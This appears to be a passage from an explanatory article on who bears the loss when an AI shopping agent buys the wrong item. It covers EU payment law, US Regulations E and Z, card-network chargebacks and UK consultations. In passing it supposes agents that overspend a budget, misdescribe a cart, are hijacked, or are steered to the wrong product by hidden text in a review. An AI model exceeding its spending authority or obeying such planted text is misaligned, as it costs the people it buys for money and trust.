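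A more direct experiment would give people a shopping request and a small budget. Half would choose the product themselves, and an agent would choose for the rest. The researchers would change one thing before payment, such as the product's condition, the total or the shop, and count how many people approved the order. They could show some participants an ordinary payment sheet and others a sheet that also named the product, and show half of each group the agent's explanation.

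The experiment should also run for several weeks, with mostly correct orders. In a single session, people might catch nearly every refurbished pair because they have just read the instructions and suspect a trick. It would be more useful to measure how often people catch one on the fortieth purchase, when the agent has been right 39 times and they are approving the order on the way to work.

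## Who bears the loss when a confirmed purchase was not what the person wanted?

Suppose the person approves that fortieth purchase and a refurbished pair of headphones arrives. Northside Audio has the $78, and the person wants it back. Who ends up with the loss depends mostly on which of these complaints the person can truthfully make:

- They never approved the payment, because somebody else used their phone or the agent paid without permission.
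- They approved it, but someone had misled them, for example with a false shop name on the sheet.
- They approved correct details, but the agent had chosen the wrong headphones.

Payment law protects people well against payments they never approved but does much less for victims of deception. Someone whose agent simply chose badly has to rely mainly on sales law and the shop's returns policy.

### An authenticated payment can still be unauthorised

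In its security target for the iPhone SE, Apple uses "user authorization" to mean the identity check and user intent together. In European law, authorisation means the payer's consent to the payment, and authentication is only evidence of that consent.

The EU has no special rules for purchases by AI agents. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they remain subject to the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and its rules on strong customer authentication. Ashurst, another law firm, explains that under PSD2 a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it.

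If a customer denies approving a payment, the bank has to prove that they did, and a record of successful authentication isn't necessarily enough on its own. An Apple Pay record is strong evidence that somebody was holding the phone, but weaker evidence that it was the customer, since a partner or child may know the passcode.

The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or phone, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving an agent the phone's passcode is grossly negligent.

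### What the new EU regulation would change

The Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2, but it isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee approved it in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come.

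The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026). PSD2 therefore governs purchases in December 2026 and probably will until late 2028.

The Council of the European Union's April compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the rule that authentication alone doesn't necessarily prove authorisation. It adds that a bank must ask the customer what happened before concluding that they approved the payment or were grossly negligent. The bank can't treat a customer's lack of evidence as proof against them. This would help someone whose agent clicked through a checkout, because they might have no record of what it did.

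Unless they acted fraudulently, customers would also bear no loss from an unauthorised payment if a bank or payment company had used an exemption to skip strong authentication. Banks would therefore have a financial reason to be careful about letting small agent purchases through without a check.

Banks would also have to let customers set a spending limit for each payment instrument. A customer could cap the card their agent uses at €80 per payment, and the bank would have to refuse anything above that. If the customer raised the limit remotely, the increase would take effect only after four hours by default. This would help protect against a hijacked agent, because the bank would enforce the limit whatever the agent did.

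#### When someone misled the buyer

The drafters accept that deception has made it harder to tell authorised payments from unauthorised ones. They say that a person may consent on "manipulated premises" and that courts should take this into account. But they rejected a general right to a refund after fraud because they thought it would cost payment companies too much and make customers less careful.

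The main new refund right covers consumers deceived by someone impersonating their bank or other payment provider through that provider's channels, such as its phone number or website. The consumer must report the fraud to the bank and the police, and loses the refund if they were grossly negligent. A consumer wouldn't qualify if a fraudulent shop labelled its total "Northside Audio", because the fraudster impersonated a shop. They also wouldn't qualify if hidden text in a product review led the agent to the wrong headphones.

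Such a buyer might still recover the money from the bank if the bank had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and didn't suspend the payment. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion, so a first purchase from an unfamiliar shop probably wouldn't be enough either.

#### Charges the shop starts later

Under both PSD2 and the new text, a shop can start a later charge without a new authentication if the customer has agreed to the arrangement. Under the new text, setting up the arrangement online requires strong authentication if a payment company is involved, but later charges don't require it if the shop starts them without any involvement from the customer.

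If the original approval didn't specify an exact amount, and the seller charges more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks from the charge to ask the bank for a full refund. This protects someone who agreed to a variable utility bill and then got a far higher one than expected. The customer's contract with the bank can remove this right in some cases, for example if the customer gave consent directly to the bank.

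If a gym's sheet showed exactly €30 a month and the gym then charged €45, the refund rule doesn't apply, because the sheet gave an exact amount. But the customer can argue that they never consented to a €45 payment. That argument is even simpler if Northside left the subscription off the sheet altogether.

These rules are a poor fit for an agent that buys headphones while the buyer is asleep. The agent acts for the buyer, so its order arguably counts as the buyer's own and needs strong authentication, which a sleeping buyer can't provide. If the shop starts the charge under an earlier agreement, the exemption from strong authentication is easier to claim. According to Osborne Clarke, one of the main open questions is what counts as valid authorisation once a buyer has delegated to an agent.

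### The United States: who had authority?

In the United States, the buyer's rights depend on whether the purchase is charged to a debit card or a credit card, although the payment sheet and button press are the same for both. Regulation E covers debit cards, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. When a thief uses a stolen card, the consumer's loss is generally limited to $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and to $500 if they tell it later. The loss can be unlimited for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer.

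A transfer isn't unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

That rule could be harsh on people who use agents. Suppose someone lets an agent use their debit card for purchases under $80 and it spends $300. The company that runs the agent is a "person" under Regulation E, though the software itself is not. A bank could argue that the consumer gave that company access, or that the consumer made the payment using the agent as a tool. If either argument succeeded, the consumer would bear the $300 loss. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the means of access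 through fraud or robbery, but it is unclear whether this protects the consumer when an attacker manipulates the agent without ever obtaining the card.

Regulation Z is more generous, limiting a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law usually determines whether there was apparent authority, which depends on how the arrangement reasonably looked to others. Someone who lets an agent shop with their credit card every week may well have made its next purchase look authorized, even if they had told it not to make that purchase.

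Protections for unauthorized payments don't help a person who approved the payment sheet, because they made the payment themselves. A buyer who double-pressed the button after the agent misdescribed the cart would struggle to call the payment unauthorized under either regulation.

But credit card users can also dispute a charge as a billing error under Regulation Z if the shop didn't deliver the goods as agreed. Under the official commentary, this includes delivery of something different from what the buyer ordered. The cardholder has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards.

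### What the payment cryptogram settles

Card networks have their own rules for dividing losses between banks and shops. When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the shop usually pays. The cardholder complains, and the issuer takes the money back from the shop through the shop's bank, a process called a chargeback.

Card networks can leave the loss with the issuer if there is good evidence that the cardholder was authenticated. Merchants call this a liability shift. A wallet's payment cryptogram can provide that evidence, because the issuer agreed to put the card on the phone and the phone checked who was using it. The shift doesn't apply to every wallet payment, since the rules vary by network, region and type of transaction.

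The liability shift covers fraud claims, in which the cardholder denies making the payment. The networks separately handle complaints about goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. A cryptogram is no defence against those complaints, because the cardholder agrees that they paid. The issuer may bear the loss if a thief buys headphones with someone's phone, but Northside bears it if it sends the wrong headphones.

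A shop that takes agent orders through Apple Pay or Google Pay can therefore expect fewer fraud losses but not fewer returns, and perhaps more returns if agents often choose badly. Some disappointed buyers will be tempted to report fraud instead of admitting that they approved the wrong item. The cryptogram helps the bank in such a dispute, but the bank shouldn't treat it as conclusive.

### What Apple expects of the user

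Apple's guidance for the ANSSI-certified iPhone 16 Pro makes users responsible for authorising all Apple Pay activity. It also requires them to pair only their own Apple Watch and protect its passcode. According to a separate security note, users should never add a card to Apple Pay while the phone is plugged into other equipment.

These conditions are for the security evaluation and don't decide who pays after a dispute. To refuse a refund, a bank would need to rely on the law and its contract with the customer. But the conditions indicate what a bank might call careless, such as enrolling a friend's face or sharing a passcode.

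The guidance also requires card networks or issuers to make sure that Express Transit payments work only for transit. Under Apple's division of duties, then, Visa or the issuer was responsible for preventing the £1,000 payment from a locked iPhone.

### Governments have started asking

The UK government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). In its plan for AI in financial services, the government also identifies uncertainty about liability as a material barrier to adoption. The consultation doesn't change anyone's rights, but it is an official admission that the present rules may be inadequate.

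In May, Freshfields (2026), another law firm, found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggested that the treatment of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, might be a guide. UK banks have to reimburse many victims of that fraud. The analogy fits a manipulated agent better than one that misread a product page, because a misreading may not involve a criminal.

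Pinsent Masons suggests that a future test might first check whether the user gave the agent authority, such as a £100 budget, and then whether each purchase stayed within it. If a purchase didn't, the company that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility.

This is a sensible way to deal with an agent that overspends. It helps less with the failures that Ashfords considers hardest, in which the agent stays within a broad permission but does something the user didn't reasonably expect. A refurbished pair at $78 is within an $80 budget, but the agent's authority to buy it depends on whether anyone can show that the user asked for a new pair. A signed mandate or a saved chat would help show that.

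### The wrong headphones

Suppose the sheet correctly showed $78 and Northside Audio, the person approved it, and the wrong model arrived. The payment is authorised under both EU and US law, so the person can't recover the money by denying that they approved it. Their other options depend on whether the seller sent a different model from the one ordered or the agent ordered a different model from the one they asked for.

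| What went wrong | In the EU | In the US, by credit card | In the US, by debit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered the right model, but the shop sent another | Claim against the shop | Claim against the shop, or a billing error claim | Claim against the shop, or a chargeback |
| The shop's page called a refurbished pair new | Claim against the shop | Claim against the shop, or a billing error claim | Claim against the shop, or a chargeback |
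| The agent ordered the wrong model, and the shop sent it | Return within 14 days | The shop's returns policy | The shop's returns policy |

If the shop sent something other than what the agent ordered, or described the item falsely, the shop is at fault and the buyer has a good claim. Using an agent changes little here, except that the buyer needs a copy of the order and may never have seen one.

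If the agent ordered the wrong model, the shop is not at fault. The new EU text leaves disputes about the underlying purchase to the buyer and the seller, apart from any reimbursement that national law or the bank's contract provides. A European consumer can still return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so the mistake might cost only the return postage. That right has exceptions, such as most hotel bookings, which makes an agent's mistakes with travel more expensive than its mistakes with goods.

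American buyers have no general federal right to return an online purchase just because they or their agent chose badly. Federal law on electronic signatures allows software to form a binding contract if its actions are legally attributable to the person it acts for. Many shops accept returns anyway, but if Northside sold the refurbished headphones as final sale, the buyer would probably have to keep them. The buyer could complain to the company behind the agent, but what that company owes would depend largely on its terms of service.
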